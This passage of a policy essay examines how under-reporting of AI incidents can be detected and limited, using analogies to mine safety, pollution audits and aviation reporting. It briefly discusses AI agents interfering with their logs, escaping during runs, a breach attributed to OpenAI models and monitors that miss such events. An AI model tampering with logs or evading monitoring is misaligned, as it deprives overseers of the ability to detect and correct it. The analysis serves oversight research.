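*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) examined underground bituminous coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010 and found substantially fewer traumatic injuries and deaths in union mines. Morantz considers these the two measures least prone to reporting bias. Earlier research, which used less comprehensive data, had found no evidence that unions reduced injuries or deaths in the 1970s and 1980s. *When Unions Save Lives* (In These Times) gives her estimates as 13 to 30 per cent fewer traumatic injuries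 and 28 to 83 per cent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wide, probably because deaths are rare.

But an earlier draft of the study found that union mines had higher rates of non-traumatic injuries and of injuries overall, according to a press article on Stanford Law School's website. Morantz thought non-union mines probably reported a smaller share of their non-traumatic injuries. Her comparison accounted for mine size, state, productivity and extraction method, among other factors. Anyone who compared only total injuries would have concluded that union mines were more dangerous, the same mistake as preferring developer A to developer B.

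The pattern is strong evidence of a difference in reporting but does not prove it. If union miners were older on average, for example, they might have had more strains in mines that were equally safe. The method also needs enough severe events to compare. Frontier AI developers have disclosed several break-ins but no deaths from loss of control, so the closest substitute is to compare events that reached outside systems with events that left no trace outside the company. A developer that discloses many external events and no internal ones may be failing to look for internal ones, or its agents may have behaved well internally.

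### Values just under a threshold

Garicano and colleagues looked for a cluster of French firms just below a size limit, and the same test can reveal adjusted figures in a safety record. In *"Effortless Perfection"* (2014), Ghanem and Zhang applied it to the air pollution index that Chinese cities reported daily. Officials had a reason to keep the index at 100 or below, because those days counted as "blue-sky days". Ghanem and Zhang tested the figures for 2001 to 2010 for a jump at that cut-off, and found that about half of the cities had reported dubious particulate pollution levels that produced such a jump.

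The size of the jump gives a rough estimate of how many cases moved. Suppose crashes must be reported when the repair bill reaches $1,000. There are 50 bills in each $100 band, except for 80 in the band just below $1,000 and 20 in the band just above it. About 30 bills have probably moved across the line. But garages may like to charge a little under a round number, so an investigator should look for a similar jump at $2,000, where no rule applies. A jump doesn't prove dishonesty either, because a company that rechecks only its high estimates produces the same jump in good faith.

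The test works best with data from both sides of the threshold. A rule that requires reports only above the threshold leaves events below it out of the official record, and California does not require developers to keep notes on events they judged not reportable. An investigator might find suspiciously few cases just above the threshold but could not check whether the missing ones were just below it.

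### Two lists of the same events

If two people search independently for the same kind of event, the overlap between their lists shows roughly how much each of them missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ events and share m, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose a developer's log contains 30 events, outside researchers have found 20, and 5 appear on both lists. The developer recorded a quarter of the events the researchers found. If it recorded the same share of all events, there were 120 in total. The two lists contain 45 different events, so about 75 appear on neither. This estimate is imprecise because only five events appear on both lists. A common correction for small samples gives a total of about 108, with a 95 per cent range from about 47 to 168.

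The estimate depends on the lists being independent, and they often are not. Suppose there are 200 events, of which 40 are conspicuous. The developer finds 24 of the conspicuous events and 6 of the others, and the researchers find 16 and 4. The lists still contain 30 and 20 events, but they now share about 10, because both searches found mostly conspicuous events. The formula gives a total of 60, less than a third of the true number. The estimate will also be too low if a developer adds events to its log after reading about them in the researchers' work.

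Other errors inflate the estimate. If the developer looks only inside its network and the researchers look only outside it, the lists will share few events however thorough the searches are. Poor matching has the same effect. If the two sides describe two of the five shared events so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls to three and the estimate rises from 120 to 200.

In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) compared the US national survey of workplace injuries and illnesses, which relies on employers' injury logs, with other records for Michigan, including workers' compensation claims. The national system missed 61 per cent of the cases, or as much as 68 per cent when they used capture-recapture to allow for cases that no source contained. The sources may have defined a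 work-related case differently, so some of the gap may not be under-reporting.

Reporting systems can also perform well on such a check. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems received reports of 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. At least ten systems besides the main one contributed reports. Air traffic management staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added details to another 7 per cent from other sources. With so many sources, most collisions would be recorded even if an airline did not report them.

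### AI incidents in securities filings

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) compares incidents in the public AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on media reports, with the filings that companies on US stock exchanges must make for investors. Of 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026, the researchers could link 307 to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's quarterly, annual and event-driven filings for the following 12 months.

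| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as an investigation | 3 |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Companies disclosed seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3 per cent. Even the general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases. A second coder agreed with none of the three "legal consequence" labels. Chincholikar and Chawla reviewed these cases and concluded that the true number of disclosed incidents was between five and seven.

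To check whether their search had missed any disclosures, they also read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents they had marked as undisclosed, and found no mistakes. If the error rate were 7.2 per cent, a sample of 40 would contain no mistakes about one time in twenty, so they give 7.2 per cent as the upper limit. Applied to all 300 undisclosed incidents, that limit would add about 22 disclosures and bring the total to 29 of 307, still under a tenth.

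The study measures disclosure to investors, not under-reporting to safety regulators. A company could report every incident to a regulator and still have the same securities filings. Securities law generally requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's false answer may matter greatly to the person it misled but hardly at all to Google's parent company. Two of the four incidents that companies described had large financial effects, about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' Cruise. No general US duty to report AI incidents applied in those years, so most companies had no safety filing to omit. The press had also already covered the incidents, so a low figure does not mean that companies kept them secret.

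The sample also leaves out developers not listed on a stock exchange. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used a larger collection of 1,901 incidents and found that companies themselves had reported 33 of them (1.7 per cent). They note that OpenAI, which their sample excludes, is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Google's owner, Alphabet.

In that study, companies had also disclosed the general type of risk involved for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies include a risk in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. This remains an interpretation, because they could not observe what each incident cost.

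More disclosure can also be less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found an association between companies' disclosures of cybersecurity risk and later breaches. The association weakened after the US securities regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks whether or not they were especially exposed. Warnings had helped identify vulnerable companies partly because not every company issued them. The weakened association closely resembles the kind of breakdown Goodhart described in 1975.

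### Checks that are possible on frontier AI

Few of these checks work on frontier AI developers today. California receives incident reports in confidence and will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries. If A and B were the only developers, such a summary might show 34 reports, but readers couldn't tell how many came from each company or estimate the 140 underlying events.

| Check | What it requires | Who could run it now |
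|---|---|---|
| Compare severe events with minor ones | Counts by severity for each developer | Nobody reliably, because severe events are too few |
| Look for values piled up under a threshold | Many measured events on both sides | Nobody, because developers have disclosed too few events |
| Compare two lists | Individual events from independent sources | State officials in principle; outsiders only for public events |
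| Plant known events | Access to a developer's monitoring | The developer, or an auditor it admits |

Near-misses could supply the numbers that severe events lack, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

California's Office of Emergency Services is well placed to compare lists of incidents, because both developers and the public can send it reports. Small numbers would still be a problem. If developers reported three incidents, the public reported two others and none matched, the simple formula for estimating the total would divide by zero. The EU's AI Office and a US agency could also compare their files, but the same developer would have written both sets of reports, so any event it had missed would be absent from both. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to ensure that government receives enough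 information about serious incidents.

Outsiders can make a crude estimate of how often OpenAI reports incidents. According to Euractiv, the company formally reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but not the wiki or RubyGems episodes, which outsiders had found or alleged. One report from three episodes is consistent with a true reporting rate of about 1 to 91 per cent, and EU law may not have required OpenAI to report the other two.

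Planting events is more promising because it doesn't depend on real failures. A tester could insert 50 simulated cases of an agent interfering with its logs and count how many the monitoring team finds. If the team found 10, its detection rate would be about 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10 to 34 per cent. Developer A noticed 20 real events, so this result would imply a total of about 60 to 200. The test can mislead if the team knows it is coming, or if real agents hide their conduct better than the simulated ones.

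Outsiders would also have to trust the result. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them, and only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so an outside estimate of a developer's detection rate depends partly on the developer's cooperation.

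A measured detection rate would nevertheless improve a safety case. Suppose a developer records no escapes in 10,000 agent runs. If its monitors catch every escape, the usual 95 per cent upper limit of three expected escapes would put the true rate below about 1 in 3,300. If they catch only 20 per cent, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to 2,000 fully monitored runs, and the limit rises to about 1 in 670. If they catch 10 per cent, the lower end of the range from the planted events, the limit is about 1 in 330.

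## Reporting rules that are harder to distort

Planted events and similar checks can show how much a reporting chain misses. Legislators can write rules that reduce these omissions, but a rule that protects one step in the chain may not protect the next. Few such rules have been rigorously tested. The strongest test involved audits of factory pollution in India, where researchers could repeat the measurements that auditors had reported.

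### Auditors that factories could not choose

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit annual environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme had strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could remove any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

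Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. From the 473 plants that had to submit audits in the regions around the state's two largest cities, they picked about half at random and changed the rules for those plants for two years.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
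| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at whatever price it agreed | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 per cent of them without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

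Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as meeting the legal standard, and many of the false figures were just below it. These false reports were about 80 per cent less common under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit was 30. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had the most reason to fear the consequences of honest reports, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator threatened closure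 or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent when the excess was under half the limit.

The experiment changed several rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The estimate for pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it falls to 0.14 if the highest half per cent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

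The regulator later made random assignment and re-checking part of its own rules, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. It also adopted a predetermined fee, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Simply inspecting more often worked less well. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes modest gains at a high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

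### What pilots gained from limited immunity

While Gujarat made false reports less profitable, aviation regulators in the United States made it less risky to report truthfully. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report unsafe events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA. NASA has no power to punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does, but with a few exceptions it cannot use the reports in enforcement.

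TinyFish's newsletter article *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* describes how NASA and the FAA protect people who report aviation safety problems. NASA removes the reporter's identity and keeps no copy of it. The FAA waives the fine for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days. The waiver excludes criminal offences, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders.

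CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by a former private pilot, gives an example of what such reports contain. Another transmission drowned out part of an air traffic controller's instruction, so the pilot heard a clearance into busy airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. A radar record would show that he broke a rule, but his report also explains why and points to a weakness in radio procedure that could mislead other pilots.

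The system had received more than two million reports by 2023. Wei and Heim credit it with revealing hazards that no other source had, and attribute its success partly to the protections and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in designing it.

The reports give aviation candid accounts of causes, but their number is a poor measure of how often anything happens, so rates have to come from other sources. NASA warns users of the database that reporting is voluntary and that its totals are only a minimum. The immunity probably adds another bias, because a pilot who strays into controlled airspace in view of a radar has much more to gain from filing than one who makes an equally dangerous mistake that nobody could have seen. A rise in reports about airspace may therefore reflect better radar. The published reports also don't identify the airline, so nobody can use them to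 rank airlines, and an airline has little reason to keep its own number down.

The US rail regulator copied this design and also gave the job to NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railways joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the design would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes also depend on labour unions, which are rare at AI companies.

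The deadlines in SAFE, a proposed AI reporting scheme, include a confidential report within four business days and public preliminary findings within 30, according to TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*. Companies would report to the alliance behind the scheme, with no independent body to hold the data and no immunity. They would take on most of the burdens of disclosure without the protection that made pilots willing to report.

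### Making developers look

A factory's outlet pipe is always there to sample, and a pilot usually knows when something has gone wrong, but an AI developer may not know that its agent has sent a message to the police. Reporting rules therefore need to make companies look for incidents. Of the ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, one covers monitoring for unexpected activity and another covers validating and securing the monitors. The agencies also recommend drills, and channels through which outsiders can tell a developer what its agents have done.

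The minimum requirements for assessments that Arnold and Llerena favour would make developers look for problems, but the wording matters a great deal. If a law required only that developers "monitor" their agents, a company could log network traffic and ignore everything an agent did inside the company's own systems. A requirement that monitors catch a stated share of planted events would be harder to satisfy with little effort, since a poor monitor would fail however well the company documented it.

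Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief also recommends more reliable agent attribution, so that people who encounter an agent can tell whose it is. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. If victims could identify the developer at once, a company would have less reason to expect an event to stay unexplained. In the testing example, a company searches for faults once outsiders have more than a one-in-four chance of finding them anyway, so attribution could encourage searching even without a new duty.

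The usual objection is that monitoring costs too much, especially for small companies, which would spend a larger share of their budgets on it. Limiting the duty to the largest training runs avoids much of this problem. If the largest developers already keep transcripts, searching them may cost little, as the speed of Anthropic's July review suggests. Real-time monitoring by people or models costs more, but that review doesn't show how much more.

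### Counting events that hurt nobody

California's rule excludes most events because they caused no injury. Kara recommends that mandatory regimes cover near-misses, and also incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft or loss of control even without harm. They would also base the reporting requirement on whether an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, for example because it was unexpected or showed a safety measure failing.

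Experience with data breaches suggests that closing an exemption can change how companies behave as well as what they report. Wei and Heim cite research on US states that exempted encrypted data from breach notification, where companies did not report thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent, possibly because companies that had to disclose such thefts took better care to prevent them.

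Near-miss reports would provide far more cases to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18 per cent caused minor or temporary harm, and 82 per cent caused none. But the same numbers support the most serious objection, that trivial reports would bury the important ones. At the hospital's proportions, an authority that received ten reports of major harm a year would receive more than a thousand in all. California's Office of Emergency Services has many other duties and would need specialists to read the reports.

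One answer is to keep near-miss reporting voluntary. A speaker quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* suggested mandatory reports for events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary ones for near-misses and operational failures. Wei and Heim find that near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary, and that researchers agree companies and staff should not be punished for reporting a near-miss. But a voluntary category gives developers a reason to classify doubtful events as voluntary and not report them.

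I think a better rule would require developers to report near-misses, but only briefly. A developer could list them in a quarterly table with a line or two on each, and officials could ask for the full file on any that worried them. The table would take little time to read, and the developer could not tell in advance which entries officials would pick. The table would be more useful with a common severity scale, which does not yet exist. The federal practices have developers set their own scoring criteria, and they list severity scores as an area for future work.

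Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to be able to revise what companies must report, because some types of event will stop being informative once engineers understand them. That is sensible, but data from before and after each revision can't be directly compared, as happened with car crashes after NHTSA's 2025 amendment. An agency could reduce this problem by asking companies to classify events under both the old and new definitions for a year.

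### Keeping the evidence, and choosing who examines it

Reviewers can question a classification only if someone has kept the facts behind it, as police forces in England and Wales did by keeping records of the original calls. Kara recommends that rules specify what data frontier developers must preserve, and the federal practices include a heading on collecting, retaining and analysing evidence. The EU's Code of Practice goes further than either US statute considered here, as its signatories commit to keeping their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. But that commitment doesn't help anyone check the events a company decided were not serious.

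The records most worth sampling are a developer's notes on events it judged not reportable. Suppose the developer keeps notes on every such event and inspectors review a random 20 per cent of them, the same share as in Gujarat. If it has misclassified one event, they have a 20 per cent chance of picking it. Their chance of finding at least one misclassified event rises to 67 per cent if there are five and 89 per cent if there are ten. Inspectors would therefore probably catch a developer that routinely stretched the definition of a reportable event, though they might miss one that did so once.

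Retained transcripts carry privacy and legal risks and are a target for thieves. Companies that fear lawsuits may also create fewer records, as companies did with written forensic reports after data breaches. A retention rule therefore has to specify what developers must log as well as how long they must keep it.

Someone also has to examine the records after a serious event. Kara recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. METR could examine the Hugging Face breach only on OpenAI's terms. Arnold and Llerena would give agencies investigative powers, because officials often can't know what to ask until after the event. Wei and Heim point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no regulatory role. Companies cooperate with it partly because participants get access to its findings.

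Developers object that investigators might leak trade secrets or security weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers. They suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This protects designs well enough, but it's less convincing for an unpatched vulnerability, where one careless sentence in a public report could help an attacker. The public version may have to wait until the developer fixes the flaw.

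AI audits have the same problem that Gujarat solved, because developers currently negotiate their own terms with the organisations that assess them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, which could do the job that engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

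This approach would be harder to apply to AI than to factories, however. Gujarat had several dozen certified audit firms to assign, but few organisations can assess a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs, as they probably would in AI, but this also gives auditors more time to become friendly with the client. A chemist can check a water reading by sampling again, whereas two competent people can read the same log and disagree about whether an AI agent deceived anyone. Re-checking will therefore work best on factual questions, such as whether a log is complete or a test machine had internet access.

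### Lowering the cost of a report

Developers usually have to file a report once they judge an event reportable, so heavy consequences for filing give them a reason to avoid that judgement. Safe harbours are meant to reduce those consequences. Kara recommends trying them out to encourage candid, early reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Brundage and colleagues also favour safe harbours, but theirs would protect good-faith safety researchers and auditors, so they would do little for a developer worried about its own report.

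Fear of lawsuits seems to discourage incident reporting in medicine. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though this figure does not measure their actual reporting.

Lowering the cost of a report should also encourage companies to look for problems. In the testing example, cutting it from 40 to 20 would be enough to make the developer test again. But a lower cost also makes doubtful cases worth filing, which brings back the problem of too many trivial reports. A safe harbour therefore needs an authority that can separate the serious reports from the trivial ones.

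Critics worry that a safe harbour could shelter negligence. Aviation addressed this by waiving only the fine and by excluding accidents and deliberate violations, so an injured passenger can still sue. But the same limits might make the waiver useless to an AI developer, whose main worry may not be the fine. In the earlier example, reporting costs a company $600,000 and staying silent costs it an expected $500,000. Suppose the $600,000 consists of $50,000 in possible fines for what the report reveals, $250,000 in legal claims that rely on the report, and $300,000 in staff time and bad publicity. Waiving the fine lowers the cost of reporting to $550,000, so a company that cares only about money stays silent. Barring plaintiffs from using the report as well lowers the cost to $300,000, and the company files.

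That wider protection is easier to defend if it covers the report but not the underlying evidence, so that a person harmed by an agent can still obtain the logs and sue over the event itself. Safe harbours therefore need to come with retention rules, because if the logs no longer exist, the victim can use neither them nor the protected report. The wider protection also needs to exclude companies that knew about a fault and ignored it, and courts will sometimes have to decide which companies those are.

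IAPS also suggests making it more expensive not to report. Developers would pay a sum before joining a scheme and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. In the example, a company that doesn't report has a 50 per cent chance of being caught, and would then lose a $400,000 instalment as well as paying the fine. This adds $200,000 to the average cost of not reporting, bringing it to $700,000, which is more than the $600,000 that reporting would cost without a safe harbour. Officials would have to judge good faith by what companies disclose when checked, because returning money according to the number of reports would pay developers for trivial ones.

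Periodic and aggregated reports are a gentler change. Arnold and Llerena argue that most events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could go into a scheduled report after a short initial notice, so that engineers can deal with the problem first. They would also let companies anonymise and combine reports, so that nobody suffers for finding problems on their own initiative. But combining reports too much would prevent the comparisons between developers and between lists of events that reveal what is missing. An agency that received the individual reports and published only totals could still make those comparisons if it had enough staff.

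Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), though it is unclear how they use it. Such exchanges can help companies fix problems quickly, but they leave officials and researchers with no record to examine.

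### Which proposals had become rules by December 2026

Most of these ideas remained voluntary or on paper.

| Step | Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Duty to monitor agents | Voluntary in the US federal practices; OpenAI has asked California for one |
| Noticing | Minimum standards for assessments | EU law requires state-of-the-art evaluation of the largest models; California leaves the content to developers |
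| Classifying | Near-misses | Voluntary in the US federal practices |
| Classifying | Training, evaluation and internal use | The voluntary US practices cover all three; California covers internal use, but only for its four narrow categories; the EU's exemption for models not yet on the market is in dispute |
| Recording | Retention of evidence | Voluntary in the US federal practices; five years for signatories of the EU Code |
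| Recording | Independent investigation of incidents | Not a requirement in California or the EU; Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028 |
| Filing | Safe harbours | None in California's or the EU's rules |
| Filing | Periodic reports | California requires summaries of internal-use assessments, normally every three months |
| Filing | Public totals | California's first are due from January 2027 |

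The rules adopted so far mostly cover filing reports, the step where a large company is already least likely to break the law. In the United States, binding rules are weakest for the earlier step of noticing that there is something to report.

Congress was considering a broader approach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a bill called FRONTIER that combines independent audits and incident reporting with emergency powers, and would override state law in three specified areas. If the bill passes, its effect will depend on how its definitions compare with those in the state rules it replaces, since a narrower federal definition could reduce what developers have to record.

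### When a new check becomes a target

Each of these rules would produce new figures that officials might use to judge a company, and some would create new distortions. For example, if officials rewarded a short delay between an event and its discovery, a developer could shorten its average delay by not searching its old tests, because only a search like Anthropic's turns up events that are 13 months old. If officials took a long list of near-misses as a sign of openness, developers would list trivial ones. If auditors planted the same kind of event every year, monitoring teams would get good at finding that kind.

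Gujarat's bonus was harder to game because it depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the college's, whether those readings were high or low. For each pollutant, Duflo and colleagues subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided the difference by the normal spread of the readings. They then averaged the results into a single score. Auditors whose readings matched the college's scored zero and earned the highest fee.

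An authority could judge AI developers in the same way, by comparing each company's records with what inspectors find in a sample of its logs. A developer that recorded all 60 of its events would then do better than one that recorded four of its 10. Neither would gain by keeping its count down, although both would still have their ordinary reasons to prevent harm.

A company could still try to influence the inspectors. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with auditors if the experiment had run longer than two years. Inspectors and staff would get to know each other much faster in an industry with only a few developers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected. This would make audits harder to prepare for, but it would also make results harder to compare from year to year.
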